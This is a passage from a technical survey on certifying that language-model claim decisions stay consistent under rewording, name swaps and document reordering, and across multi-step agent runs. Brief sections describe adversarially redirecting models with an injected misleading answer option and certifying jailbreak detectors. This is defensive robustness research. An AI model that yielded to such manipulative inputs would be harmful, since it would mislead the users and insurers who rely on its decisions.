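*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids this problem by certifying only replacements from a list of synonyms. It randomly replaces each word w with one from a larger set P(w) of up to 100 related words, instead of masking words.

If a claimant replaces w with a synonym w′, the copies draw from P(w′) instead. Suppose the two sets have the same size and share a fraction q of their words. The random draws for the two versions can then be paired so that they coincide with probability q. If R words change, the share of copies that get a given answer changes by at most

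1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_R

With p = 0.9 and an overlap of 95% for every word, the method certifies at most nine changes. Ye and colleagues prove that improving this bound requires knowing more about the model than its probabilities on the original text.

Each word's set is built by following chains of synonyms. If a chain connects at most 100 words, they all have the same set, so swapping one for another doesn't change the smoothed model's output. This is ideal for "bicycle" and "bike" but harmful for "thieves" and "robbers" if the policy distinguishes between them.

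On film reviews from IMDB, SAFER with BERT gave a correct and certified answer for 87.4% of the texts, even if an attacker could replace every word with a synonym at once. With a smaller network, it reached 81.2%, compared with 79.7% for the best earlier method, which used interval bounds. With 20 words per set, the smaller network was right on 88.5% of the reviews, but only 65.6% were certified. Increasing the sets to 1,000 words lowered its accuracy to 67.5%, but almost all of its correct answers were certified.

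### CluCERT

*CluCERT*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, combines masking with synonyms and works with large language models that are available only through an interface. It has four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and the method keeps only the most important ones.
2. The method makes 1,000 copies. In each, it keeps a random selection of words and replaces the rest with synonyms.
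3. It computes an embedding of each copy, groups similar copies into clusters, and discards all but the largest cluster. This filter is meant to remove copies whose meaning has drifted.
4. The model answers the remaining copies, and the method computes the certified radius from the votes.

The tests used GPT-3.5 on 2,000 texts from each of AG News, SST-2 and GSM8K (a set of school arithmetic problems). SelfDenoise, one of the methods compared, masks words and has a language model fill the gaps.

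| Method | Average radius, SST-2 | Average radius, AG News | Average radius, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

The clustering filter adds only about 0.1 words to the average radius. Looking up synonyms makes CluCERT about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise, which needs a language model to fill the gaps in each copy.

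These radii are better read as estimates than as guarantees, because the method departs from the masking proof in several places. The proof requires the original and the changed text to produce the same copy whenever the mask hides the changed words. SelfDenoise can meet this condition if its language model receives only the visible words. But CluCERT's synonyms depend on the hidden words. If a claimant changes "bicycle" to "television", a copy of the original may contain "bike" where a copy of the changed text contains "TV". The filter causes a similar problem because it decides whether to keep a copy based on the other copies, so a copy may count for the original but not for the changed text.

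The method also counts changes in the shortened text, but changing one word in the full text could alter which words the ranking keeps. Its appendix uses p in the bound as a shortcut, assuming that the model's answer is roughly independent of whether a changed word is visible.

The problem with "locked" also appears in the arithmetic results. The stated guarantee covers any replacement of a word, so a certificate for one change covers replacing "five" with "six", which normally changes the correct answer.

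### Added, deleted and moved words

The methods so far compare texts word by word, so they don't cover a sentence added to the claim. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes random words without leaving a placeholder and can certify insertions, deletions and substitutions together.

Insertions are the simplest case. "It rained that evening" adds four words. If the method deletes each word with probability 0.9, it deletes all four with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. When that happens, the remaining text has the same distribution as a copy of the original. If p is 0.9, at least 0.66 · 0.9 ≈ 59% of the new claim's copies get "covered", which is enough for a certificate. The same calculation certifies up to five added words, whatever they are and wherever they appear, but not six.

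AdaptDel deletes a larger share of longer texts, because deleting 90% of the words leaves about 20 in a 200-word claim but only one or two in a 14-word claim. In tests on four datasets whose texts averaged between 134 and 270 words, it increased the average certified radius by more than half compared with earlier methods, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

Ordinary rewording still involves too many edits. Turning Anna Novak's original claim into the version that begins "On 3 March burglars forced the lock" takes 12 insertions, deletions or substitutions, although the original has only 14 words. Moving the theft amendment to the front means deleting and reinserting the whole document. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edits is only a syntactic substitute for similarity of meaning.

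### Applying the method to large language models

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certified a smoothed version of GPT-4o that detects harmful requests. Their noise replaces tokens with random ones. To find the worst case, they fix how often the base model is correct on noisy copies of the original request, then choose which copies it gets right so that it is correct as rarely as possible on noisy copies of the changed request. This is a knapsack problem, a standard type of optimization problem, and an algorithm can solve it efficiently after grouping similar copies. The average certified radius was 2.02 tokens.

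A claims model reads long policy documents along with the claim, and masking the policy would make its terms unreadable. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) separates the fixed parts of a prompt from the part a user can change, and randomizes only the part the user can change. An insurer could leave the policy intact and mask only the claim. In the formula, h would then count only words in the claim, and the certificate would cover only changes to the claim.

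*RobustMask* (2025) extends the masking argument to document ranking, and *SMSR* (2026) extends it to the entries that an agent retrieves from its memory.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *CertMoE* that existing certificates often fail for mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to a few experts. On SST-2, standard attacks broke more than 30% of the certificates. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to routing, because a changed word can activate different experts and so change the function the model computes. But the masking proof needs only that identical copies get the same answer, or the same answer probabilities. Routing doesn't violate this condition unless the choice of experts depends on other users' requests. The failures may instead come from errors in how the earlier methods compute radii, or from attacks on the base model instead of the smoothed one.

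Their own method first certifies that the most frequently used experts stay within a larger pool, then certifies a network restricted to that pool. This takes about twice as long. In their tests, it reduced the share of broken certificates, sometimes to zero.

### Answers in free text

A majority vote needs answers that repeat, but if the claims model writes a paragraph for each of the 1,000 copies, all the paragraphs may differ. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, use an oracle to group responses with the same meaning and count the votes for each group. They add noise only to images and leave changes to the prompt's wording for future work, but the vote would work the same way for masked text.

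Suppose the oracle sorts responses into two groups and misplaces 5% of the responses in each. An observed majority of 85% then corresponds to a true one of about 89%, by the same correction as for judges that make mistakes. Such errors make the majority look smaller than it is, so ignoring them is safe. It is not safe if the oracle errs mainly in one direction, for instance by overlooking conditions attached to a verdict. The certificate covers only which group a response falls in, so two variants may still get responses that differ in details the oracle ignores.

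### One claim at a time

A certificate applies only to the variants of one claim, and no useful smoothed model can have a certificate for every input. As with near-paraphrases, a chain of one-word changes can lead from a covered claim to an uncovered one, so a model that answers both correctly must change its answer at some step. Neither the text before that step nor the text after it can have a valid certificate for even a one-word change.

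The insurer therefore has to try to certify the answer to each new claim. With Zeng and colleagues' settings, answering a claim takes 1,000 calls to the base model, and certifying the answer takes another 5,000. Seferis and colleagues argue that one hundredth to one thousandth of the usual number of samples can be enough, with little loss in the certified radius. If certification fails, the insurer can refer the claim to an adjuster.

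## Building the invariance into the model or its input

If software always puts the policy documents in the same order before the model reads them, the order in which they arrived can't affect the answer. This invariance by construction comes from the system's design rather than the model's weights, so it still holds after retraining, and the insurer doesn't have to certify it for each claim. Training on shuffled documents only makes order effects rarer. But invariance by construction requires an exact description of the changes that shouldn't affect the answer. We can give one for document order and, with some difficulty, for a list of names, but not for rewording.

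Order effects persist in current products. In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Jev 1.13 and Mercury Decide, two commercial models from September 2026 that choose from a list of options. A single shuffle of the options changed 4.7% of Jev 1.13's answers and 7.6% of Mercury Decide's. Repeating the identical question changed only 1.3% and 0.7%, respectively.

### Group actions, invariance and equivariance

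A permutation π rearranges documents, for example by swapping the first two. The permutations of k documents form a group because doing nothing is a permutation, carrying out two in a row gives another permutation, and each can be undone. The group acts on the model's inputs. We write π·x for the input x with its documents rearranged by π, and applying h and then g is the same as applying the combined permutation gh. For the general terms and the theft amendment, the group has two elements, "leave" and "swap". For five documents, it has 5! = 120 elements.

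A model f is invariant if rearranging the documents doesn't change its output:

f(π·x) = f(x)

It is equivariant if rearranging the documents rearranges the output in the same way:

f(π·x) = π·f(x)

Suppose a model scores how relevant each document is to the claim and gives the general terms 0.3 and the amendment 0.9. If we swap the documents, an equivariant model returns 0.9 and then 0.3, so each document keeps its score. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) sets this requirement for models that rank products for a customer and notes that standard language models don't meet it.

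### Three constructions and their proofs

A network is invariant if all its layers are equivariant and its last step ignores the order. For two equivariant layers L₁ and L₂,

L₂(L₁(π·x)) = L₂(π·L₁(x)) = π·L₂(L₁(x))

and the same holds for any number of layers. If the last step r satisfies r(π·z) = r(z), the permutation has no effect on the final output.

Averaging makes any model invariant. It runs the model on every rearranged input and takes the mean:

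F(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g·x), summed over all g in the group G

For a rearranged input h·x, the sum contains the terms f(gh·x). As g runs through the group, gh runs through every element exactly once, so the sum has the same terms and F(h·x) = F(x). If the original model gives "covered" a probability of 0.9 with the general terms first and 0.6 with the amendment first, the averaged model gives 0.75 for both orders.

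Canonicalization chooses one representative for each set of equivalent inputs. A function c is a canonicalization if c(g·x) = c(x) for every g. The new model is F(x) = f(c(x)), which is invariant because F(g·x) = f(c(g·x)) = f(c(x)) = F(x). Sorting documents by title is an example if a further rule, such as comparing the full texts, breaks ties.

Averaging and canonicalization only require running the model, so they work through an online interface, whereas changing the architecture requires access to the network's internals.

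### Set-Based Prompting

In *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) showed how to hide the order of documents from an existing transformer without retraining it. Their method, Set-Based Prompting, makes two changes to how the network processes the documents.

It first changes the position numbers. Suppose two tokens precede the documents, the general terms have five tokens and the amendment has three:

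| Text | Normal positions, general terms first | Normal positions, amendment first | Set-Based Prompting, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| General terms | 3–7 | 6–10 | 3–7 |
| Amendment | 8–10 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| Claim and question | from 11 | from 11 | from 8 |

It also changes the attention mask, which determines which tokens each token can attend to. Normally a token attends to everything before it. Under Set-Based Prompting, a token in the amendment or the general terms attends only to the introduction and to earlier tokens of the same document. The claim and the question come after the two documents and attend to both.

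Attention computes a weighted sum of value vectors, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The order of the documents can therefore affect the answer only through the position numbers or the mask, and Set-Based Prompting makes both independent of that order. As a result, the vector that the first layer computes for each token is the same for any order of the documents. Each later layer starts from the previous layer's vectors, so its vectors are also the same, and so is the answer.

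Both changes are necessary. With shared position numbers but the normal mask, the second document could attend to the first but the first could not attend to the second, which would reveal their order. In tests that applied one change at a time, the new mask removed much more of the order effect than the new positions did. Labels such as "Document 1" and "Document 2" would put the order back into the text. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that numbering the options of multiple-choice questions improved accuracy but removed the guarantee.

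The new mask slightly reduces computation, because the network skips all attention between documents. But it also prevents the tokens in one document from using the content of another. If the amendment deletes clause 4 of the general terms, for example, only the tokens after the documents can combine the deletion with the content of the clause.

The first tests of Set-Based Prompting used models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions, with the answer options treated as unordered. On common-sense questions, every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct had an accuracy within the range set by two orderings of the options. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran several models on all 24 orderings of the four options. Set-Based Prompting did at least as well as a typical ordering for the Llama 2 models, but only as well as the worst ordering for Llama 3.

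Newer models lose far more. When Teng and colleagues applied the method without training to Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on five sets of questions was 48% and 51%. The same models reached 80% and 78% after being fine-tuned to choose among lettered options. The fine-tuning makes this comparison overstate the loss, but even without it the models answered 76% and 66% of a separate set of validation questions correctly.

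McIlroy-Young and colleagues hid a fact in one of ten documents and compared processing all ten in parallel with processing them in a few groups. A small number of groups worked best, which suggests a compromise, but the order of documents within each group could still affect the answer.

### Training models to read unordered input

Much of the loss comes from showing a model a format that it never saw in training. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, therefore fine-tuned two Llama 2 models on about 12,000 MMLU questions in the Set-Based Prompting format. Standard training, which only raises the probability of the right answer, made accuracy worse. They had success with a loss that compares the answers:

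loss = max(0, 1 − (p − n))

Here p is the average log-probability per token of the right option, and n is the same average for the most probable wrong option. The loss is zero when p exceeds n by at least 1.

The gains carried over to two sets of questions the models hadn't trained on. On one set, each fine-tuned model got more questions right than its original version did, even when the original was counted as right if it answered correctly in at least one of two orderings. Fine-tuning on the same questions in the normal format helped less. The models still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

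*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) changes the architecture further by letting the text outside the documents attend to everything in the prompt, including what comes later. The documents still can't attend to each other directly, but information from both can reach the introduction in one layer and pass from it to either document in the next. The representations of an amendment's tokens could therefore contain some information about clause 4.

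The proof uses matrices. Let X hold one row for each token, and let P be the matrix that rearranges the rows when the documents change places. An attention layer computes AXW, where A contains the attention weights and W is fixed. The weight between two tokens depends on their content, their position numbers and whether the mask lets one attend to the other. None of this changes when the documents move, so the new weight matrix is PAPᵀ. The layer's output is then

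(PAPᵀ)(PX)W = P(AXW)

because PᵀP is the identity matrix. Every token keeps its vector and merely moves to another row. The tokens after the documents don't move at all, so the answer has the same probabilities as before. In practice, Egressy and Stühmer had to evaluate the model with 32-bit numbers to keep rounding from breaking the equality.

The table shows their results for Gemma 2B, a small model that they fine-tuned separately for each set of questions. The vote runs the normal model on every ordering and takes the most frequent answer. For the questions with five options, they tested only 24 of the 120 orderings.

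| Questions | Options | Normal model, average over orderings | Normal model, right in every ordering | Vote over orderings | Set-LLM, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 2 | 84.0% | 77.3% | 84.2% | 85.8% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 3 | 74.3% | 64.0% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| ARC (school science) | 4 | 56.3% | 26.9% | 60.2% | 65.0% |
| CSQA (common sense) | 5 | 77.9% | 68.5% | 78.7% | 80.2% |

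Across five base models, Set-LLM did better than the vote in 16 of 20 comparisons. Egressy and Stühmer conclude that invariance requires no trade-off, but Teng and colleagues later found one. They rebuilt Set-LLM, whose code wasn't public, on Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B. It averaged 75.5% and 72.1%, about five or six points below the models trained on lettered options. On a test with no matching training data, it was 12 to 16 points behind. They attribute this to letting the prompt attend in both directions, which changes how every layer of a pretrained model computes. An insurer would therefore have to measure the loss on its own model and claims.

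None of these experiments required the model to combine several long documents. The retrieval test comes closest, but a single document contained the answer.

### Making added options harmless

Invariance to the order of items doesn't limit how much an item's content can influence the answer. Teng and colleagues added an option whose text falsely named another option as correct. With Set-Based Prompting, this changed the model's answer to the named option on 55% of questions for Gemma and 31% for Qwen. With Set-LLM, it did so on 23% for Gemma and 15% for Qwen.

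Their own model, Prism-1, can't be redirected this way. It scores each option in a separate block of text that can attend to the question but not to the other options, then applies softmax to the scores. An added option can win, but it doesn't change the ratios between the other options' probabilities, so their ranking stays the same. Teng and colleagues use R. Duncan Luce's 1959 theorem to show that, if every option has a positive probability, only rules of this form both ignore the order of the options and always preserve these ratios. Prism-1 averaged 79.5% for Gemma and 78.0% for Qwen, close to the models trained on lettered options.

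This design suits a choice between separate options, such as which department should handle a claim. It doesn't suit policy documents, because an amendment has to change how the model applies the general terms, and a model that scores each document on its own can't make that change.

### Averaging and sorting

Averaging over every order of k documents takes k! runs, which is 120 for five documents and about 3.6 million for ten. Averaging over only the k rotations of the order received takes k runs and puts each document in each position once, but the result can still depend on the order received. For three documents A, B and C, the rotations of ABC are ABC, BCA and CAB, while the rotations of ACB are ACB, CBA and BAC. The two sets have no ordering in common, so their averages can differ.

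Zhang (2026), in *IJev*, measured the effect on five models. For Qwen3-1.7B, one shuffle of the options changed 37.8% of answers on average. Averaging over rotations reduced this to 19.5%. Starting the rotations from a fixed order, such as the sorted one, makes the result exactly invariant. This is an instance of frame averaging, which Omri Puny and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way to average over a small, suitably chosen part of a group.

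But the sorted order still influences the answer, because the k rotations cover only one of (k − 1)! classes of orderings. Zhang reduces this influence by sorting the options by their scores from the first average, averaging over the rotations of the new order, and repeating for up to 20 rounds. Accuracy was similar to a single average, but the probabilities matched actual success rates better. With 20 options, 20 rounds take 400 runs.

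| Method | Runs for five documents | Works through an interface | Order received can affect the answer | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all orderings | 120 | yes | no | balanced out |
| Average over rotations of the order received | 5 | yes | yes | partly balanced |
| Average over rotations of the sorted order | 5 | yes | no | partly balanced |
| Sorting | 1 | yes | no | remains |
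| Set-Based Prompting or Set-LLM | 1 | no | no | removed |

Sorting the options takes almost no compute, but it doesn't remove any position bias the model has. When Teng and colleagues sorted options from Z to A instead of from A to Z, 7.2% of Gemma's answers and 8.5% of Qwen's changed, while accuracy stayed the same.

Sorting can turn a random error into a systematic one. Suppose two assessors, Adler and Zimmermann, disagree about the damage to a cellar door, and the model tends to give more weight to the report that comes first. If the reports arrive in random order, each assessor benefits about half the time. If the software sorts them alphabetically by author, Adler benefits every time. The insurer could instead derive the order from the claim number, using a fixed formula whose output looks random. Each file would then always have the same order, but neither assessor would have an advantage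 across many claims.

The sorting key can also interfere with other guarantees. If the software sorts documents by their text and one of them begins with the claimant's name, changing "Novak" to "Harris" may change the order and therefore the answer. Sorting by document type avoids this.

A special architecture takes more work than sorting, and the accuracy results don't clearly favour either approach. *DeciForm* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared otherwise identical models trained with sorted options and with isolated ones, similar to those in Prism-1. Neither kind of model changed any answer when the options were reordered. Isolation raised accuracy from 76.7% to 77.4% for a Qwen model and from 75.3% to 76.2% for ModernBERT, a smaller model, but took 2% and 12% more time per decision. However, Tian and colleagues trained each version only once, and in Teng and colleagues' tests sorting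 was ahead by 1.6 and 0.7 points, which could be chance.

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) describes PINE, another method that needs no training. PINE treats every document the same in the attention mask and position numbers, but requires extra computation. Teng and colleagues note that accuracy can still vary with the order under this approach. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) reports an impossibility result for having the transformer restore a standard order internally, even when it receives a description of the shuffle, although an ordinary sorting program can do this easily.

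### Averaging over swapped words

Groups can act on words as well as documents. Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues (2022), in *Equi-Tuning*, apply averaging to pretrained models and prove that, for a large class of groups, the result is the equivariant model closest to the original. The group can be as small as a single swap g that exchanges "man" with "woman" and "he" with "she". At each step of the text, their method runs the model on the prompt and on the swapped prompt, swaps the words back in the second set of probabilities, and averages the two. The resulting model satisfies

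P(g·y | g·x) = P(y | x)

for every prompt x and response y. If we could define such a swap for two claimants, a letter rejecting Anna Novak's claim would be exactly as probable as the corresponding letter to Jamal Harris.

Basu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 without training it further. They generated 500 short texts for each demographic group and task and had a classifier rate how favourably the texts described people. The differences in ratings between groups shrank, and the model predicted ordinary text about as well as before. The small differences that remained came from the classifier, which rated the same sentence differently when "gay" replaced "straight".

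Other experiments used SCAN, a set of artificial commands that a model translates into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. A small recurrent network that had seen "jump" only on its own during training got 0% of the longer commands with "jump" right. Averaging over the swap of "jump" and "run", followed by brief fine-tuning, raised this to 97.9%. The swap supplied the information the network lacked, that the two verbs behave alike. The improvement is large, but SCAN has a tiny vocabulary and an exact grammar.

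Combining groups multiplies the computation required. Three independent swaps produce 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 versions of each input, and 120 document orders with 100 names produce 12,000. *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023) presents a design for such combinations. On an extension of SCAN with up to eight versions of each input, the design performed about as well as full averaging.

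Natural language often lacks exact swaps. For example, "his" in "took his bicycle" and "him" in "called him" both become "her". A word-by-word program can't determine which one to restore, so the swap has no inverse and the proof fails. The insurer can avoid this by generating both versions of each claim from a template with marked pronouns. Basu and colleagues also require the user to divide the vocabulary into words that the swap exchanges and neutral words that it leaves alone. They offer a relaxed version that exempts some words, but it gives no guarantee for whole sentences.

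The requirement can also be too strong. If every word in "The patient is pregnant, and" is neutral, the swap leaves the prompt unchanged, so the averaged model must continue with "he" as often as with "she".

### Why these constructions don't cover rewording

Rewordings don't form a group with a known action. A rule such as "put the date first" doesn't apply to a claim without a date. Replacing "burglars" with "thieves" can't be undone, because the new text doesn't show which occurrences of "thieves" were in the original. Restricting the group to exact swaps of synonyms would miss most of the ways claimants reword a story.

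We can still average over paraphrases that a language model generates. But the model starts from the text it receives, so two wordings of a claim lead to two different distributions of paraphrases. If f is the probability of "covered" and F its average over these paraphrases, then

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ TV(Q(·|x), Q(·|x′))

where Q(·|x) is the distribution of paraphrases of x and TV is the total variation distance. The averaged model is exactly consistent if the paraphraser produces the same distribution for both wordings, which is itself a relational property of a language model.

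No program can canonicalize every text by its meaning. If a program could give two texts the same standard form exactly when they mean the same, it could decide whether any two texts mean the same by comparing their forms. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this even for statements of first-order logic, a formal language with exact rules of meaning. Ordinary claims are much simpler than the statements in that proof, but they have no exact rules of meaning.

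If a language model extracts the relevant facts, such as "bicycle, cellar, locked, 3 March", the consistency problem moves into this normalizer, as it did for irrelevant context. Consistency may be easier to test there, because short lists are easier to compare than free text. If a deterministic model decides from the list alone and 2% of pairs of rewordings lead to different lists, at most 2% of pairs get different answers. An adjuster can also read the list and correct it. But the normalizer can merge claims that should stay separate. If it turns both "got into the cellar" and "broke into the locked cellar" into "locked", the system gives both claims the same answer and may be wrong about one.

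A structured intake form removes the need for the normalizer by restricting what claimants can enter. Suppose the form offers 20 types of item, 6 places, 3 answers about the lock (yes, no, unknown), and two yes-or-no questions, one about forced entry and one about whether the theft happened while the policy was in force. There are then 20 · 6 · 3 · 2 · 2 = 1,440 possible inputs. The insurer can run the model on all of them, have adjusters check every answer, and then replace the model with a table.

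The claimant now has to do the interpreting. If half the building had a key to the cellar, two claimants may tick different boxes, and no property of the model can correct that.

### Consistent errors and lost information

Averaging can make a model consistently wrong where it was sometimes right. Suppose the general terms exclude bicycles but the amendment covers them, so the right answer is "covered". The model gives "covered" a probability of 0.6 when the amendment comes last, and answers correctly, but only 0.2 when it comes first. The average is 0.4, so the averaged model answers "not covered" in both orders.

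Averaging hides the disagreement between the two orders, which was a useful warning. The insurer could instead run both orders, give the verdict if the two answers match, and refer the claim to an adjuster if they don't. This rule is also invariant, because it uses the same two answers whichever document arrives first.

The results for Set-LLM show that a consistent model can still often be wrong. On the school science questions, the model based on Gemma 2B gave the same answers in every ordering of the options, and 35% of those answers were wrong.

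Too much invariance also destroys information that the model needs. Egressy and Stühmer's first two steps removed all position numbers and the usual mask, which left a network that ignored the order of all words in the prompt. It answered 32% of the science questions correctly, while guessing would give 25%.

They also describe a subtler failure, which occurs if the items share position numbers but can attend to each other freely. Take these two sets of statements:

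- "The cellar was locked." "The garage was open."
- "The cellar was open." "The garage was locked."

Both sets contain the same words at the same positions, so the network's output can't depend on which room was locked. The mask that separates the statements solves this by letting "locked" attend to "cellar" but not to "garage".

Even the complete method fails if the items have a meaningful order. Brown and McIlroy split excerpts from company reports into four groups of five sentences and asked a model to summarize them with the groups unordered. The summaries were clearly worse than those of the normal model, and fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions didn't help. In their example, the normal summary described a company's growth, the effect of the pandemic and the cuts that followed, while the unordered one listed only some of the cuts.

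An insurer therefore has to decide which parts of a file are unordered. The order of sentences in a claim matters, because "Anna Novak locked the cellar" means something different before the sentence reporting the theft than after it. Whole documents can be unordered if each one is dated. But if two undated amendments set different limits for bicycles and only their place in the file shows which is newer, sorting by title and Set-Based Prompting both remove the information needed to decide the claim.

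## Extending a guarantee to agents and multi-step controllers

Suppose an agent handles Anna Novak's claim from start to finish. It can look up policies and past claims, request documents, pay money and send letters. It may take 50 actions, and each one affects what the agent reads next. Before asking for a guarantee, the insurer has to decide what two runs of the agent should have in common.

### What two runs should share

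There are three main options, from the weakest to the strictest:

- The final result: both runs end with the same verdict, or with the same entries in the insurer's records.
- The side effects: both runs make the same payments, send the same letters and change the same records.
- The sequence of actions: both runs make the same tool calls, including lookups, in the same order.

Take two runs on the theft claim:

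1. Look up the policy, look up past claims, pay €400, send a letter of approval.
2. Look up past claims, look up the policy, pay €400, send a letter of approval.

The second run violates the strictest requirement, although the order of the two lookups is harmless. A requirement that ignored order altogether would be too weak, because it would accept an agent that mistakenly pays before it looks up the policy. A compromise is to treat two sequences as equivalent if we can turn one into the other by swapping neighbouring actions that don't affect each other. Antoni Mazurkiewicz introduced this idea in 1977 for programs that run in parallel. Swapping the two lookups doesn't affect the insurer's records, but the model still reads them in a different order, which may change what it does later.

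Comparing only the final results can miss unequal treatment. An agent might approve both claims but ask only Jamal Harris for a police report. Comparing side effects reveals this difference. The insurer should also count how many times each side effect occurs, since otherwise a run that pays a claim twice would match a run that pays it once.

The verdict misses even more of the differences between runs in another study. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran each of 50 medical-record tasks five times with identical inputs. Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7 placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the set of orders differed between runs. In 28 tasks it recorded a different code, value or dose. Yet in 22 of the 43, the benchmark failed all five runs. Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.05 placed different orders in only 3 of 20 tasks. Both models are small and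 compressed, so these rates don't carry over to leading models. The number of tasks with at least one difference also grows with the number of reruns, so the share of pairs of runs that differ is easier to compare between studies. That share was 78% for Llama and 8% for Qwen.

The arguments an agent passes to its tools vary more between runs than its choice of tools. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequences of tool names and 0.69 for the arguments. The final texts matched exactly in fewer than 5% of cases. Differences in arguments had no detectable relation to success, but in the medical tasks an argument could be a dose. For the claims agent, the amount and recipient of a payment have to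 match, but the greeting in a letter can differ.

Yagubyan also found that tasks with consistent tool sequences had a success rate of 90%, compared with 61% for the others. Part of this link comes from the scoring, which counted a run as successful only if it used the required tools. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agreement between runs at the second step was little better than chance at predicting whether the agent's most frequent answer was right. Many differences in the path therefore seem to have no consequences, which is a reason to compare runs by their results and side effects.

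*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) compares agents by their end states but formally requires only that both runs pass a check or both fail it, so two runs that fail in different ways satisfy the requirement. On 20 tasks, success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when Gupta reworded the instructions and added distractors and corrections. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures outcomes and action sequences separately. Across 15 models, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose. The paper's measure of robustness to rewording divides one average success rate by another, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as they do in benchmark accuracy.

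### How small differences add up

Let a history be everything the agent has read and done so far. Suppose that, for every history the two runs can share, the total variation distance between their distributions over the next action is at most ε. We can then pair the runs step by step:

1. While the histories are the same, draw the two next actions together. For each action, take the smaller of its two probabilities. These minimums sum to at least 1 − ε, so we can arrange the draws to coincide with at least that probability while each run keeps its own distribution.
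2. If the actions coincide, the environment responds to both in the same way. Give both runs the same response, so that the histories are still the same.

The runs therefore stay identical for T steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ᵀ

| Difference per step, ε | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.904 | 0.605 | 0.134 |
| 0.001 | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.819 |

With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, the probability of any event, such as a payment, differs by at most 0.395 between the two versions of the claim. No smaller bound follows from ε alone. Suppose the agent never asks Anna Novak for a police report but asks Jamal Harris with probability 0.01 at each step. The probability that it asks him at least once in 50 steps is then 0.395, which equals the bound.

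Two histories count as the same under a name change if they differ only in the name. The environment must also treat the two names alike. If Jamal Harris has three earlier claims on file and Anna Novak has none, the agent may have good reason to act differently. A test therefore needs a copy of Novak's records under Harris's name.

Nobody can measure ε on every possible history, but an insurer with access to token probabilities can estimate the distance between whole runs. The method Price and colleagues used for single responses also works here. The insurer records runs on the first version of the claim and multiplies the probabilities of the agent's actions under each version. The environment's probabilities are the same under both versions, so they cancel in the ratio and the insurer doesn't need to model the environment.

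This estimate counts every difference in wording, so it may be close to 1 for long runs even if the agent does the same things. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), the text of repeated runs of one coding agent typically first differed at the fifth token at temperature 1, and at the 56th at temperature 0. The insurer can group actions by meaning, so that two wordings of the same query count as one action. But the model's next step depends on the exact wording, so the bound ε must then hold for every pair of histories that match in meaning.

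### When feedback corrects or enlarges a difference

The formula (1 − ε)ᵀ assumes that two runs stay different once they differ, but the environment can return them to the same state. For example, if the agent mistypes a policy number in one run, the database returns an error, the agent tries again, and both runs continue with the same record.

Suppose two runs separate with probability ε at each step, and separated runs return to equivalent situations with probability r. In the long run, they are apart for a share

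ε / (ε + r)

of the time. With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.2, this is 4.8%, however many steps the agent takes. With r = 0, the probability that they are apart reaches 39.5% after 50 steps and continues to rise.

Feedback enlarges a difference when the agent's action determines what it reads next. A slightly different search may return the general terms without the theft amendment, and every later step then relies on the wrong rules. Some actions are also irreversible. After the agent sends a rejection letter, the claimant may complain or give up, and a second letter doesn't undo that.

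Agents can also be misled by their own mistakes, which remain in the text they read. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that a similar pattern appears in about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failed runs on three agent benchmarks. These estimates are rough because they come from reading descriptions of the failures.

Measured recovery rates vary widely. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B later corrected only 19% of its erroneous steps on two benchmarks with tools. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), which looks at pairs of errors within a run, agents recovered from 57% of the later errors. The rate was 76% when the two errors were of the same type and 48% when they were of different types. The agents may have learned from the first error, or some types of error may be easier to correct. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes recovery easier by saving the agent's text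 and its environment together, so that the agent can return to an earlier point. This works only for an environment the software controls, so it can't undo outside actions such as mailing a letter.

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, define a measure that includes later effects. For two situations s and s′,

U(s, s′) = E[d(a, a′)] + γ · E[U(next s, next s′)]

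Here a and a′ are the next actions in two independent runs. A language model compares them and sets d to 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The factor γ, which is below 1, gives later disagreements less weight. If D is the total weighted disagreement between two runs, then

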